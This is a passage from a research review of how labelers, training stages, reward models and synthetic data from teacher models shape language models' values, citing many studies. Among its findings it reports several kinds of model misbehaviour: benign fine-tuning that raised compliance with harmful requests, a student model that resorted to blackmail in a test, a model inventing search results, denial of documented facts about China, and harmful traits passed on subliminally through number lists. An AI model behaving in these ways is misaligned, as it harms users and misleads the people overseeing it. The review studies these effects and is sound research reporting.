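Two larger datasets cover many more countries. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 English-speaking people born in 75 countries. The participants held 8,011 conversations with 21 language models and rated the answers on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect".

The ranking of the models varied with where participants came from. Compared with the overall ranking, Google's PaLM 2 fell four places among Americans, a small Llama model fell seven among participants from Asia, and Mistral 7B rose seven among those from Africa. Some of this variation may be chance, because random samples of 100 participants also produced very uncertain rankings. The ranking also varied with the subject of the conversation. Zephyr 7B did well in conversations about controversial subjects and poorly in those without a set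 theme.

Participants chose their own topics, and their choices differed too. For example, Americans asked about abortion more often than people from any other region. Labelers who write prompts as well as rate answers therefore also influence which subjects a model is trained on. But ratings differed even when people asked the same question, such as whether God exists, so differences in topic do not explain all the variation.

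Kirk and colleagues then simulated letting small panels choose a model for everyone. Panels of American men chose models that suited the US sample less well than those chosen by mixed panels. Compared with the choices of representative panels, the models chosen by panels of 100 White participants suited the US sample as a whole slightly better but suited non-White participants less well. No model had more than a 45% chance of being a participant's favorite among the four they saw. These results apply to choosing between finished models, since the study did not train any.

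Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, surveyed 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Participants chose among four answers to everyday requests. Three of the answers deliberately differed in their values; for someone grieving, one might appeal to religious faith and another offer secular comfort. In all five countries, most people's choices averaged out near the middle, but substantial numbers leaned in each direction, so a labeler's country is a poor guide to which values that labeler will reward.

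The 21 language models in the study varied much less than the human participants. Their English answers almost always favored secular values and self-expression over tradition and security, a combination that matched only 41% of the human preferences.

This uniformity limits what labelers can teach a model. When Zhang and colleagues generated four answers independently, as developers usually do, only 15% of the sets of four contained an answer that leaned toward traditional values. Raters who prefer such answers usually had none to choose. Asking the model to write four answers with diverse values raised that share to 60%.

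To test the effect on training, Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4o, in place of human raters, consistently choose the answer closer to a given value. When the answers came from ordinary sampling, the fine-tuned models expressed that value more strongly than the original model about half the time, close to chance. When the answers were deliberately varied, the fine-tuned models did so about 70–90% of the time. GPT-4o applied a single value to every choice, so human raters who share only a slight leaning would probably shift a model's values less.

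So a vendor could replace its whole workforce without much effect on a model's values if the answers being compared all express the same values. The change may affect vocabulary more, because answers that express the same values can still use different words.

Zhang and colleagues' public dataset could be used to train models on individual countries' preferences, though they did not do this themselves. It contains 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 paid annotators in the same five countries, and at least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts. Two-thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English, so a researcher who trained one model on the Brazilian data and another on the American data would change the language along with the raters.

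### The same examples in nine languages

Changing only the language of the training data can change a model's behavior. In *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning*, Hawkins, Rawal and colleagues (2026) used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to write 1,000 harmless questions and answers in English and translate them into Chinese, Danish, Greek, Hindi, Irish, Portuguese, Spanish and Tagalog. They then fine-tuned six small models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families on each language version.

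The researchers then gave each model 440 harmful requests, in English and in the language of its training data, and measured how often it complied. Although none of the training examples concerned safety, compliance changed considerably, and the changes depended on the model, the training language and the language of the request.

- **Gemma 3, 4 billion parameters:** English training data hardly changed its compliance with English requests, and other languages generally reduced it. But after training in Portuguese, the model complied with four times as many Portuguese requests as before.
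- **Gemma 3, 1 billion parameters:** Compliance rose sharply after training in every language except Irish, and often doubled.
- **Llama 3.2, 3 billion parameters:** Training in any of the nine languages increased compliance with English requests. When the requests were in the language of training, compliance rose for only four of the nine.
- **Qwen3, 0.6 billion parameters:** Compliance fell after training in every language except Chinese. This may reflect general damage to a very small model, which also became less likely to comply with harmless requests.

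These changes did not consistently match changes in general ability. The smallest Llama model, for example, became more willing to comply with harmful English requests while its score on a general-knowledge test fell. Hawkins and colleagues used stronger training settings than usual, but they still found changes in some models with a gentler setting. They did not test large models, so the size of the effect in a commercial reasoning model is unknown.

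The changes probably occurred because refusals are less stable in some languages than in others, and even harmless training can disturb them. They don't reflect the attitudes of Portuguese or Chinese speakers, since one model wrote all the examples and translated them. The same effect could distort any comparison between national cohorts who work in their own languages. If a model trained on Brazilian labelers' answers refused less often than one trained on American labelers' answers, the cause could be the Portuguese text alone rather than Brazilian values.

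The White and Black cohorts in Ali and colleagues' experiment may also have differed in this way. Many White participants were probably German and rated German text, while most Black participants were probably American and rated English text.

### How well a labeler's background predicts ratings

Other studies appear to contradict the idea that cohorts matter. In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) combined five American datasets in which 2,614 people rated texts for intimacy, offensiveness, politeness, safety or sentiment. They trained Llama 3 to predict each person's rating, using the same kind of architecture as a reward model. Some versions received only the text, while others also received the rater's demographics (age, gender, race and education), an identification number, or both.

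Demographic information improved the predictions a little, and the identification number improved them much more. Once the model had the number, adding demographics made no substantial difference. For people whose ratings the model had never seen, demographics were almost useless.

Orlikowski and colleagues also explain why demographics had seemed to help at all. The improvement came mostly from raters whose combination of traits was unique in the test data. A profile such as "a woman aged 40 to 44 with a college degree" then identifies one person, much as a name would, and the model can learn her individual habits. There was little or no improvement for raters with common profiles.

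Other researchers have found stronger group patterns. In *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives*, Xu, Derricks and colleagues (2025) built a model that can send different raters' judgments to different specialized parts. It predicted ratings better than competing models on datasets with a lot of disagreement, including one with over 17,000 raters of toxic comments. But the model also learned each rater's individual habits, so it is unclear how much demographics contributed to its success.

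Cai and Zafarani (2026), in *When Does Demographic Information Help?*, tested predictions of hate speech ratings by people who did not appear in the training data. Information about raters' demographics helped most when raters had largely agreed about the training examples but disagreed about the test examples. In the clearest case, it raised a standard accuracy measure from 64.7 to 66.0, where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. It made no difference in two other cases. Randomly reassigning the demographic labels made predictions worse, which suggests that the small gain was real.

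Together, these studies show that an American's age, gender, race or education is a weak predictor of how they will rate a particular text. All the raters in the study by Orlikowski and colleagues lived in the United States, so it can't show how well country would predict ratings. Its accuracy measure also counts only whether the model predicts the exact rating. If taking demographics into account raises the predicted chance that someone calls a text offensive from 60% to 65%, the most likely rating stays the same, so the measure records no improvement.

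### Why a small group difference can still change a model

A trait of labelers, such as their country, can matter when a model learns from thousands of people even if it barely helps predict one person's choice. Suppose labelers in one country prefer a certain style 52% of the time, close to the 52.4% measured for chatbot vocabulary, and labelers in another prefer it 48% of the time. Knowing a labeler's country would let someone guess their choice correctly 52% of the time, barely better than chance.

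Preference training responds to the average of many choices, in which individual differences largely cancel but a shared leaning remains. In the earlier worked example, with β = 0.1, a 52% preference for a phrase gave the model a 69% chance of choosing it. By the same formula, a model trained on the second country's ratings would choose the style 31% of the time.

Orlikowski and colleagues mention the ecological fallacy, the mistake of inferring how individuals behave from their group's average. It is also a mistake to conclude that two groups have the same average because their individual members are unpredictable.

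Real changes in a workforce would usually have a smaller effect than a complete switch between countries. If a vendor went from equal numbers of labelers in the two countries to 70% from the first, the overall preference for the style would rise from 50% to 50.8%. By the same formula, the model would then choose that style about 58% of the time. The preference must also be consistent across kinds of writing. If labelers in one country prefer a style in business letters but dislike it in advice, the two effects could cancel.

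The number of labelers matters too. If labelers within a country vary in how often they choose the style, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, two teams of 1,000 from the same country would typically differ by about 0.9 points, far less than the four-point gap between the countries. Two teams of 40, the size of OpenAI's team for InstructGPT, would typically differ by about 4.5 points. With teams that small, hiring different people in the same city could change a model as much as moving the work abroad. An experiment that compares one small team from each country cannot separate the effect of the country from the effect of which people were hired unless it also includes a second team from each.

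## At which training stage values enter a model

Labelers contribute nothing to pretraining, so if a model already has its values when pretraining ends, replacing the labelers would change little. Researchers have tested this in two ways. Some measure the same values at successive checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at different points in its training. Others train each of several base models on each of several datasets to see whether the base model or the dataset makes the difference. The two methods seem to give opposite results, mostly because they measure different things.

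### Following a model through its training

In an early comparison of training stages, *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation*, Ryan, Held and Yang (2024) asked nine models from the Llama 2 and Mistral families 245 survey questions that people in seven countries had also answered. They measured how closely each model's answer probabilities matched the spread of answers in each country. The table shows, in percentage points, how much closer Llama 2 was to American opinion than to opinion in three other countries.

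| Compared with | Llama 2, base | Llama 2, chat |
|---|---|---|
| Jordan | 0.3 | 4.5 |
| China | 1.4 | 3.1 |
| Nigeria | −2.5 | 3.5 |

The other chat models moved in similar ways, and the balance between American opinion and German or Australian opinion hardly changed. Post-training evidently brought these models closer to American views, but this could have happened without American raters. Of the four finished chat models, only Llama 2 Chat learned from human preferences, while the other three learned from ratings supplied by GPT-4.

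Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, trained the models themselves, so they could separate the effects of SFT from those of preference training. They started from four Llama 3 and Qwen 3 base models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. At each checkpoint, the model answered each of 550 questions five times. The questions covered 11 contested topics, such as whether to stop immigration. GPT-4o then estimated how likely each answer was to support, oppose or stay neutral on the topic. Two of the researchers checked 100 of these judgments and agreed with 92%.

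Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) changed the models' stances quickly. Training on WildChat, a dataset of real conversations between users and GPT-3.5, raised the neutral share of Llama 3B's answers about immigration by 38 percentage points, and that share was close to its peak after 9% of the training steps. Training on Alpaca, a dataset of model-written instructions and answers, left the neutral share almost unchanged and raised the supportive share by 15 points. These shifts match the stances in the datasets, where about 72% of the relevant WildChat examples are neutral and 67% of Alpaca's are supportive. Both datasets are meant to teach models to follow instructions, and neither was designed to teach a view on immigration.

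Bhatia and colleagues report that preference training on two public datasets then caused "minimal to no" drift, but their figures support this only for some topics and algorithms. On climate change, training on one of the datasets raised the share of supportive answers by 1 point with DPO, 20 points with PPO (the usual reinforcement learning algorithm in RLHF) and 27 points with SimPO, a method related to DPO. The PPO and SimPO increases are larger than Alpaca's effect on immigration.

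Where stances did not change, it was probably because the preferred and rejected answers in these datasets differ mainly in length, tone and style. To test this, Bhatia and colleagues had a Qwen model write a supporting and an opposing answer to each of 9,453 prompts. When they marked the supporting answers as preferred, DPO raised Llama 3B's support on immigration by 53 points. PPO barely changed it, probably because PPO penalizes drifting from the starting model. Raters can therefore change a model's values if the answers they compare express different values, as Zhang and colleagues also found when they deliberately varied the answers.

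Evidence from commercial reasoning models is similar. For *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* (2026), Google DeepMind's interpretability researchers applied only SFT to the pretrained versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash. The resulting models scored much like the released versions on safety tests, which suggests that later training stages added little. Google DeepMind attributes most of Gemini's safety-relevant behavior to pretraining and SFT together, and warns against assuming the same of other model families. The comparison doesn't show how much pretraining and SFT each contributed. Google DeepMind's *Why Do Naive SFT Filters for Safety Properties Fail* reports that deleting the SFT examples that display an unwanted trait is often a surprisingly poor way to remove it.

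*The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026) distinguishes how often a model gives in to pressure from a user from which questions it gives in on. For Olmo 3 7B, the study compared the pattern of questions at each checkpoint with that of the finished model, on a scale where 1 means identical. The score never rose above 0.15 during pretraining, even when the model gave in often. After SFT it was 0.89 for the reasoning version and 0.53 for the ordinary assistant, and DPO brought both above 0.9. The reasoning version's pattern therefore appeared almost entirely during SFT, but QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1 had written much of the data for that stage, so the pattern did not necessarily come from labelers.

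### Crossing base models with fine-tuning data

A checkpoint study shows when a value appears. It does not show whether different data would have produced a different value, and an imprint from labelers requires exactly that. A crossed experiment tests it directly:

1. Choose two base models, A and B, and two fine-tuning datasets, 1 and 2.
2. Train each base model on each dataset with the same settings, which gives four combinations. Repeat each several times with different random seeds to see how much scores vary by chance.
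3. Give every model the same test.
4. Compare models that share a base with models that share a dataset.

Suppose the test measures how often a model sides with tradition, and the scores are as follows (the numbers are invented).

| | Dataset 1 | Dataset 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Base model A | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Base model B | 0.30 | 0.20 |

If one company sells base model A trained on dataset 1 and another sells base model B trained on dataset 2, customers see a score gap of 0.40 and can't tell whether the base model or the dataset caused it. The full table, with both base models trained on both datasets, shows that changing the base model moves the score by 0.30 and changing the dataset moves it by 0.10. If dataset 1 raised A's score but lowered B's, the dataset's effect would depend on the base model. To study labelers, a researcher would use data labeled by two different cohorts as the two datasets.

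*Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky, 2025) applied this design to 32 cognitive biases. To test for anchoring, in which an irrelevant number influences a judgment, the study asked the model what share of a budget to allocate, either directly or after asking whether the share should exceed 74%. The difference between the average answers in the two conditions gives a score between −1 and 1. The study used two base models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, and two datasets, Tulu-2 and Flan, with three random seeds for each combination.

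Itzhak and colleagues treated each model's 32 scores as a point in space and measured the distances between models. Models with the same base were on average about 11% closer together than models with different bases. Models that shared a dataset were only about 4% closer, a difference that was not statistically significant. A clustering algorithm that was not given the models' origins grouped them almost perfectly by base model. Versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other developers had fine-tuned showed the same pattern.

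The groups are loose, however. Grouping by base model scored 0.10 on a standard measure of separation, where 1 is perfect. In a more detailed analysis of individual scenarios, grouping by dataset was significant too, though weaker. T5 and OLMo differ in size and architecture as well as training text, so the base model's effect does not come only from the text. Cognitive biases are also a poor stand-in for contested values, because there is no obvious reason for labelers in Manila and New York to differ in how strongly an irrelevant number affects their judgments.

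The experiment explains how checkpoint studies and crossed studies can both be right. One of its tests measured belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument's logic by whether its conclusion is believable. OLMo scored 0.04 before fine-tuning and −0.32 afterwards, while T5 went from −0.03 to 0.50. A checkpoint study would trace both biases to fine-tuning. But when Itzhak and colleagues swapped the fine-tuning datasets, most OLMo models still scored negative and most T5 models positive. So the bias emerged during fine-tuning, but its direction depended largely on the base model.

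In *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models*, Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025) studied a trait closer to what raters reward, testing every combination of two starting models, two feedback datasets and two training algorithms. In their test, someone asks for an opinion of, say, a cake that deserves one star out of five, and the model chooses among eight descriptions. From many such choices, they estimated how much weight the model gave to being informative, to sparing the listener's feelings and to how the speaker comes across.

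Qwen gave more weight to information than Llama did, regardless of the dataset and algorithm used to train them further, and most of the change happened in the first quarter of training. The feedback data also had an effect, since both models ended up giving more weight to feelings after training on HH-RLHF, which contains human ratings, than after training on UltraFeedback, which is synthetic. The datasets also differ in their prompts and aims, so this effect can't be attributed to the raters alone.

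Murthy and colleagues began with instruction-tuned versions of Qwen and Llama, which Alibaba and Meta had already post-trained. Some of the starting model's lasting effect could therefore come from the labelers and teacher models those companies used.

### Reward models have leanings before they see a rating

Developers build the reward models used in RLHF from language models. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) examined ten leading public reward models built on Google's Gemma or Meta's Llama. They asked each model questions such as what, in one word, is the greatest thing ever, and recorded the reward for every token in its vocabulary. Of two reward models that the same developer trained on the same preference data, the one built on Gemma scored versions of "Love" highest, and the one built on Llama scored versions of "Freedom"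 highest.

To measure this more broadly, the researchers used lists of words that experts had coded for agency (individual goals, as in "success") or communion (relationships, as in "friends"). They used 54 questions, half about the best things and half about the worst. When the question was about the best things, Llama reward models ranked agency words higher than Gemma reward models did, and Gemma reward models ranked communion words higher. The pattern reversed for questions about the worst things, which is consistent with a real difference in what the models favor. The differences were medium-sized, about 0.4 standard deviations.

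The same split appears in the word probabilities of the pretrained models, before any post-training. Christian and colleagues also inverted the formula for preference training. If training multiplies a word's probability by an amount that depends on its reward, the logarithm of the ratio of two models' probabilities for that word gives the reward that would turn one model into the other. They weighted this reward to ignore words that neither model would use. When they calculated the rewards that would turn Gemma into Llama, "Freedom" scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of model sizes, and the gap generally grew with size.

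They then trained Gemma and Llama reward models on identical ratings. With 77,000 comparisons, the gap between the two narrowed during the first third of training and then stopped closing. Closing most of the gap took roughly 100,000 comparisons or more, and a Qwen reward model still differed from both after 100,000 comparisons. These models had only 2 or 3 billion parameters and the test uses one-word answers, so the number needed may be quite different for a large commercial model. For comparison, DeepSeek trained R1's helpfulness reward model on 66,000 pairs.

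Ratings make reward models more alike, but two companies that bought the same ratings could still end up with reward models that favor different values.

A reward model's preferences can also fail to reach the language model trained with it. Ryan and colleagues used the reward model behind the chat model Starling to score countries as answers to 554 questions, such as which has the best flag. The resulting ranking had a correlation of 0.93 with American opinion in a 2017 Gallup poll. But training did not transfer this ranking to Starling, whose own ranking stayed close to that of its base model, Mistral. Ryan and colleagues suggest this is because the training prompts rarely included such questions.

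### Whether later training can undo earlier values

In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) took American survey questions on which two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, had different majority answers. They trained three base models on mixtures of the two groups' answers, varying one group's share from 0% to 100%. On questions covered in training, the models favored the larger side more strongly than the data did. When the models reasoned before answering, their answers stayed close to the proportions in the data. This suggests that if most of the people writing a reasoning model's training examples share an opinion, the model would favor it in about the same proportion, though GPT-5.4 wrote the reasoning in this study's examples.

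To test whether political leanings could be reversed, Liu and colleagues made eleven copies of Llama 3.1 8B whose answers ranged from almost wholly Republican to almost wholly Democratic. A second round of SFT on a roughly even mixture of Republican and Democratic answers brought all of them back to balance. DPO on an even mixture changed their leanings little, and the most extreme copies needed a clear majority of opposing answers to reach balance. Some training sequences that included GRPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm behind R1, could not restore balance with any mixture.

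If this holds for real training data, people who write examples can overrule earlier examples more easily than raters can. But every training example in the experiment on reversing a leaning asked for an opinion, which is far from typical. The study's examples also came from survey majorities, so the study shows what happens to opinions once they are in the data, not how strongly real labelers would introduce them.

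Training on unrelated subjects can also weaken a value. *Helpfulness Hurts* (2026) compares two kinds of post-training on a version of Llama 3.1 8B that had learned compassion toward animals from synthetic text between pretraining and post-training. The model scored 32 percentage points higher on an English test of moral concern for animals after training on code than after training on general helpfulness data. Reasoning models do much of their post-training on mathematics and code, so they may keep more of their earlier values than ordinary chat models do.

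The claim that values come from pretraining can also mean only that a pretrained model distinguishes between moral concerns. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that pretrained models already represent five kinds of moral concern as separate directions in their internal activity, and that post-training selectively rearranges them. A model needs such distinctions to predict what people write about morality, but it can have them without, for example, ranking fairness above loyalty.

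### Why differences between Chinese and American models do not isolate labelers

Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators*, found that models from different regions make different moral assessments, and that the same model's assessments change with the language of the prompt. They concluded that a model's ideology appears to reflect its creators' worldview. "Creators" could mean labelers, executives, engineers, regulators or the writers of the pretraining text. Buyl and colleagues also found that Chinese models with a domestic focus differed from those with an international focus, which shared nationality can't explain.

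Such a comparison covers only two of the four cells in the crossed design. A Chinese and an American model differ in pretraining text, law, company policy and written guidelines, and may also have different labelers. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) makes this point about political refusals and does not infer the effect of regulation from a model's origin. Its two experiments instead keep the model and the substance of the request the same. One changes only the political target, and the other changes the potential for collective action and the political slant.

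Law is the best-documented alternative to labeling as an explanation for model behavior. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) cites China's Cybersecurity Law of 2017 and a set of content rules from 2020, which require companies to filter content and penalize those that don't. Companies comply both through training and through filters on their online services. These service filters block an answer regardless of what the model would have said, so an answer can be blocked even if no labeler influenced the model.

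*InfoOps Bench* (2026) tried to distinguish this kind of censorship from general caution. It tested how often 19 models complied with requests to work with 50 factually grounded claims critical of China's government, such as claims about the detention of Uyghurs, and compared this with their compliance on other political topics. Compliance dropped by less than 10 percentage points for ten models. Claude Opus 5 complied more often with the claims about China (83%) than with harmless ones (70%). *InfoOps Bench* attributes part of the low compliance of two Chinese labs' models to censorship, some of which the provider applies outside the model.

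Other restrictions are in the models themselves. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* cites research in which DeepSeek-R1's evasions persisted across languages and passed to models distilled from it. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) identifies an internal feature in both DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 that it labels Chinese government alignment. This evidence shows that training introduced these restrictions, but pretraining text, example answers, ratings and deliberate policy could all have contributed. Bladon (2026), in *It's the humans, not the data*, attributes geopolitical bias to post-training. Even if that is right, the bias could come from the people who wrote the guidelines rather than the annotators who followed them.

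The differences also depend on how researchers ask. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2026) tested five models from the United States, France and China by having them choose between pairs of 15 countries, such as which has better "vibes" or higher life expectancy. The models were asked each question with no stated purpose and also as part of writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. Between contexts, the gap between the average ranks of richer and poorer countries (the Global North and South) changed by an average of 1.9 places on subjective questions and 0.4 on factual ones.

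All five models favored the Global North more when the question was asked alone, as researchers normally ask it, than they did otherwise. Even so, Mistral, Qwen and Claude, whose developers are French, Chinese and American respectively, leaned toward the Global South overall on subjective questions. For such preferences, the developer's country does not predict the direction of the bias.

### Written principles as a rival to raters' taste

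Developers can argue that raters' personal values matter less now that written principles define how a model should behave. In constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, a model revises its answers to fit a list of principles and then judges which of two answers fits them better. People still rated helpfulness in that work, but a model applying the principles replaced them in judging harmfulness.

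*Adversarial Alignment* (2026) describes a Chinese method in which one model writes hostile political prompts, a second answers them and a third criticizes the answers. The written instructions explicitly require answers in line with "core socialist values" and Chinese law. The political content comes from whoever wrote those instructions and from the models that carry them out, so a data labeling vendor's choice of country would have almost no effect on it.

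Some of the evidence fits the developers' reply. If the answers in a preference dataset hardly differ in stance, as Bhatia and colleagues found, raters have few chances to express their values. Refusals concentrated on subjects restricted by Chinese law also look more like the result of a rule than of many people's individual preferences. But neither finding shows that a written specification set the values of a particular American reasoning model. Training on WildChat and Alpaca also gave models a stance on immigration without anyone writing a principle about it.

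Principles also need interpretation. A rule to be honest but kind does not settle what to say about a bad cake, and the Qwen and Llama models that Murthy and colleagues studied balanced honesty and kindness differently. As with rubrics, a model that acts as judge decides the cases that the principles leave open, so handing the work from people to a model mainly changes whose judgment decides those cases.

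The crossed design could measure how much the written rules leave to labelers' judgment. Two cohorts of labelers would each apply two versions of a specification, and researchers would train a copy of one base model on each of the four resulting datasets. If the developers are right, models that share a specification should resemble each other whichever cohort did the labeling. The prompts would have to include cases that the specification does not settle, because differences between cohorts are most likely to appear there.

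## What models inherit from data written by other models

When a developer uses a model instead of labelers to write examples or judge answers, the resulting data reflects that model's habits and preferences, some of them learned from labelers. A student model trained on the data can acquire them. In some experiments, students have even picked up traits that seem unrelated to the training text.

### How developers make synthetic data

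A typical pipeline has four steps.

1. **Choosing prompts.** Developers collect questions from examinations, public datasets or users' conversations, or have a model write new ones. This determines which subjects the student practices and usually in which languages.
2. **Sampling the teacher.** The teacher answers each question once or several times. Its wording, language of reasoning, values and way of working all enter the data here, along with the effects of any instructions the developer gave it.
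3. **Filtering.** A program compares the final answers with a key, or a judge model removes answers that seem poor or touch on an unwanted subject.
4. **Training the student.** The student usually learns from the remaining text by SFT. Some developers train on the probabilities that the teacher gave to each possible next token, which contain more information than the token it chose.

Filtering removes a habit only if the habit tends to occur in the answers that the filter rejects. By Bayes' rule,

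share after filtering = share before × (pass rate of answers with the habit ÷ pass rate of all answers).

Suppose 30% of a teacher model's solutions begin by praising the question, and a filter discards solutions with wrong answers. If the solutions with praise are correct as often as the others, their share stays at 30% however many the filter discards. If 60% of them are correct, compared with 50% of the others, their share rises to 34%. A judge model that gives higher scores to solutions with praise would raise the share further, so filtering with a judge can add a stylistic preference to the data as well as remove one.

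### Reasoning habits and style

A student model can lose its base model's reasoning habits and adopt its teacher's. *Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning* (2026) counts how often models backtrack (abandon a step and try another). The base model, Qwen3-8B, backtracked in every trace, 11.9 times per 1,000 tokens. The teacher, Kimi K3, wrote the 40,000 training traces and backtracked in them 0.23 times per 1,000 tokens. After supervised fine-tuning, the student backtracked 0.27 times per 1,000 tokens, and further training on its own outputs barely changed that rate.

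However, Kimi K3 may not normally reason this way. The developers gave it the correct product of each reaction and asked for a concise trace under fixed headings. As with human labelers, a habit in the data may come from the instructions rather than from the model that followed them.

Student models also pick up their teachers' vocabulary. *Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL* (2025) compares DeepSeek-R1 with a student trained on its traces and finds that, on competition mathematics, the two use logical connectors and human-sounding expressions with similar frequency. Language mixing can also spread through training data, as it did to the version of Llama trained on R1's outputs. *LLM See, LLM Do* (2024) used more than 26 measures to track how synthetic data affects students' style, social bias, toxicity and calibration (how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy).

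Distillation partly amplifies what the student model could already do. *Where Did This Sentence Come From?* (2025) compares the probability of each sentence a distilled model writes under the teacher and under the student before training. Some sentences are much more probable under the teacher, but others were already likely under both models, and distillation only made them more frequent.

Training on one subject can also change behavior in others. In *O1 Replication Journey*, Huang, Zou and colleagues (2024) selected about 5,000 samples of mathematical reasoning that were distilled from OpenAI's o1 and contained self-reflection. They used GPT-4o mini to translate the samples into Chinese, trained Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct on both versions and tested it on other tasks.

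| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Resisting a false claim in the question | 89.7% | 92.7% |
| Safety, Flames questions | 91.0% | 92.5% |
| Safety, WildSafety questions | 92.0% | 86.5% |
| General factual questions in Chinese | 69.1% | 62.7% |
| Planning requests from Auto-J, scored by experts | 81.6 | 88.0 |
| Planning requests from LIMA, scored by experts | 77.2 | 87.2 |

The student sometimes produced made-up search results as if it had used a search engine. Huang and colleagues give this as a main reason for the factual errors. Some of the other changes are small. The drop on WildSafety, for example, is 11 of 200 questions.

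The experiment shows that training on mathematical traces can change how a model handles false claims and dangerous requests. But Huang and colleagues did not train a second student on another teacher's solutions, so the changes could come from long, reflective reasoning in general rather than from o1. GPT-4o mini's translations may also have affected the student's behavior.

### Values in answers to ordinary questions

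Researchers can isolate the teacher's contribution by keeping the questions the same and changing which model answers them. Google DeepMind did this in its work on why SFT filters fail, training the pretrained version of Gemini 3 Flash on 10,000 of Olmo 3's prompts with answers from different teachers. When Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the answers, the student often doubted that the year was 2026 and resorted to blackmail in a contrived test. It did both less when trained on Olmo's original answers, which came from QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. A third trait, expressing distress when repeatedly told it was wrong, depended little on the teacher.

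The same experiment shows why deleting suspicious data can fail. Removing the 734 prompts for which an answer mentioned a date had almost no effect on the student's doubts about the year. Keeping those prompts but replacing Gemini's answers with Olmo's largely removed the doubts. Deletion leaves the student without examples for such cases, and it seems to generalize from Gemini's other answers instead.

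In *Imprinting*, Tang and Yen (2026) tested whether a value can pass from one model to another through correct answers to science questions. They trained two versions of Qwen3-32B to make opposite choices when a business goal conflicts with human safety. One version avoided harm in 56.3% of test scenarios and the other in 24.9%. These teachers then answered the same science and mathematics questions, and Tang and Yen kept only the questions that every teacher had answered correctly at least once. They trained student models from other families, or from an older Qwen generation, on one correct answer per question.

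| Student | Harm avoidance, cautious teacher | Harm avoidance, reckless teacher | Gap in points | Gap without the telltale tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 58.7% | 31.0% | 27.7 | 19.6 |
| Granite 4.1 8B | 51.5% | 28.0% | 23.5 | 9.5 |

The gap between the two Qwen students was almost as large as the 31-point gap between their teachers. Much of it came from about 2% of the tokens, where one teacher wrote a word and the other would have written a different one. Excluding an equal number of random tokens from training did not shrink the gap much in either student. A list of banned words wouldn't work, because these tokens include common words such as "how", which matter only in some contexts.

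The difference remained when another model rewrote the answers, and the rewriting sometimes added a leaning from the rewriter. Later preference training made the student models more cautious but did not remove the difference.

The effect was weaker when Tang and Yen repeated the experiment with Mistral teachers, and Granite students showed hardly any difference. The teachers' leaning also had no consistent effect on whether students refused harmful requests. Tang and Yen had deliberately widened the differences between the teachers, so a slight leaning that a teacher acquired from its labelers might have no measurable effect on a student.

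Political positions can pass between models in a similar way. In *Open distillation of hereditary traits*, Conmy (2026) had Qwen3.5-9B answer 20,000 of Olmo 3's prompts and trained Llama 3.2 3B, an American base model, on the answers. On 90 questions about subjects such as Tiananmen and the Uyghurs, the Qwen teacher denied about 44% of the documented facts. The Llama student denied about 35%, even after Conmy had removed every training example that a classifier flagged as sensitive to China. The Llama model without this training denied about 1%.

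Only 4 of the 20,000 examples had been flagged, so almost all of the effect must have come from the rest. Conmy mentions early follow-up work suggesting that general political content may be responsible. Here too, adding good answers worked better than deleting bad ones. When Conmy added 660 questions about China with honest answers from Google's Gemma, the rate of denial fell to about 5%.

Liu and colleagues also found that opinions can pass from one model family to another. They trained Llama models on the survey answers of particular American groups, then used them as teachers for smaller Qwen, Llama and OLMo models. The students acquired the teachers' preferences even though the distillation data contained no explicit opinion questions.

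### Traits that pass through lists of numbers

In subliminal learning, a teacher model passes a trait to a student model through data that has no apparent connection to the trait. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues told a teacher that it loved owls, had it continue lists of random numbers, and discarded any output that contained something else. They then trained a student, GPT-4.1 nano, on the numbers. When asked for its favorite animal, the student said "owl" about 12% of the time before this training and over 60% afterwards. A control student, trained on numbers from a teacher that had not been told it loved owls, showed no similar change.

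The same happened with other animals, with harmful tendencies, and with code and reasoning traces instead of numbers. But the preference did not pass from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model, and Cloud and colleagues concluded that teacher and student must share a base model. They argue mathematically that if two models start from the same weights, training one on the other's outputs moves it in the direction the other has already moved, whatever the outputs are about.

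Others have confirmed the effect but found that it varies with the model and the type of data. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría, 2026) repeated the animal experiment and added tests with preferences for actors and politicians, and with chess moves as training data. After training on numbers from a teacher that favored Donald Trump, a Qwen student named him in about 78% of answers, compared with 0.06% for the control. Preferences transferred less well through chess moves than through numbers, and a Ministral model acquired almost no preference in any version of the experiment. Some Qwen students became less likely to name the animal their teacher favored.

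In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) used small models whose pretraining is public to test how much the teacher and student models must have in common for subliminal learning to occur. They counted the training runs in which the student favored the teacher's preferred animal more than every control student did.

| What teacher and student share | Runs above every control | Median gain in those runs, in points |
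|---|---|---|
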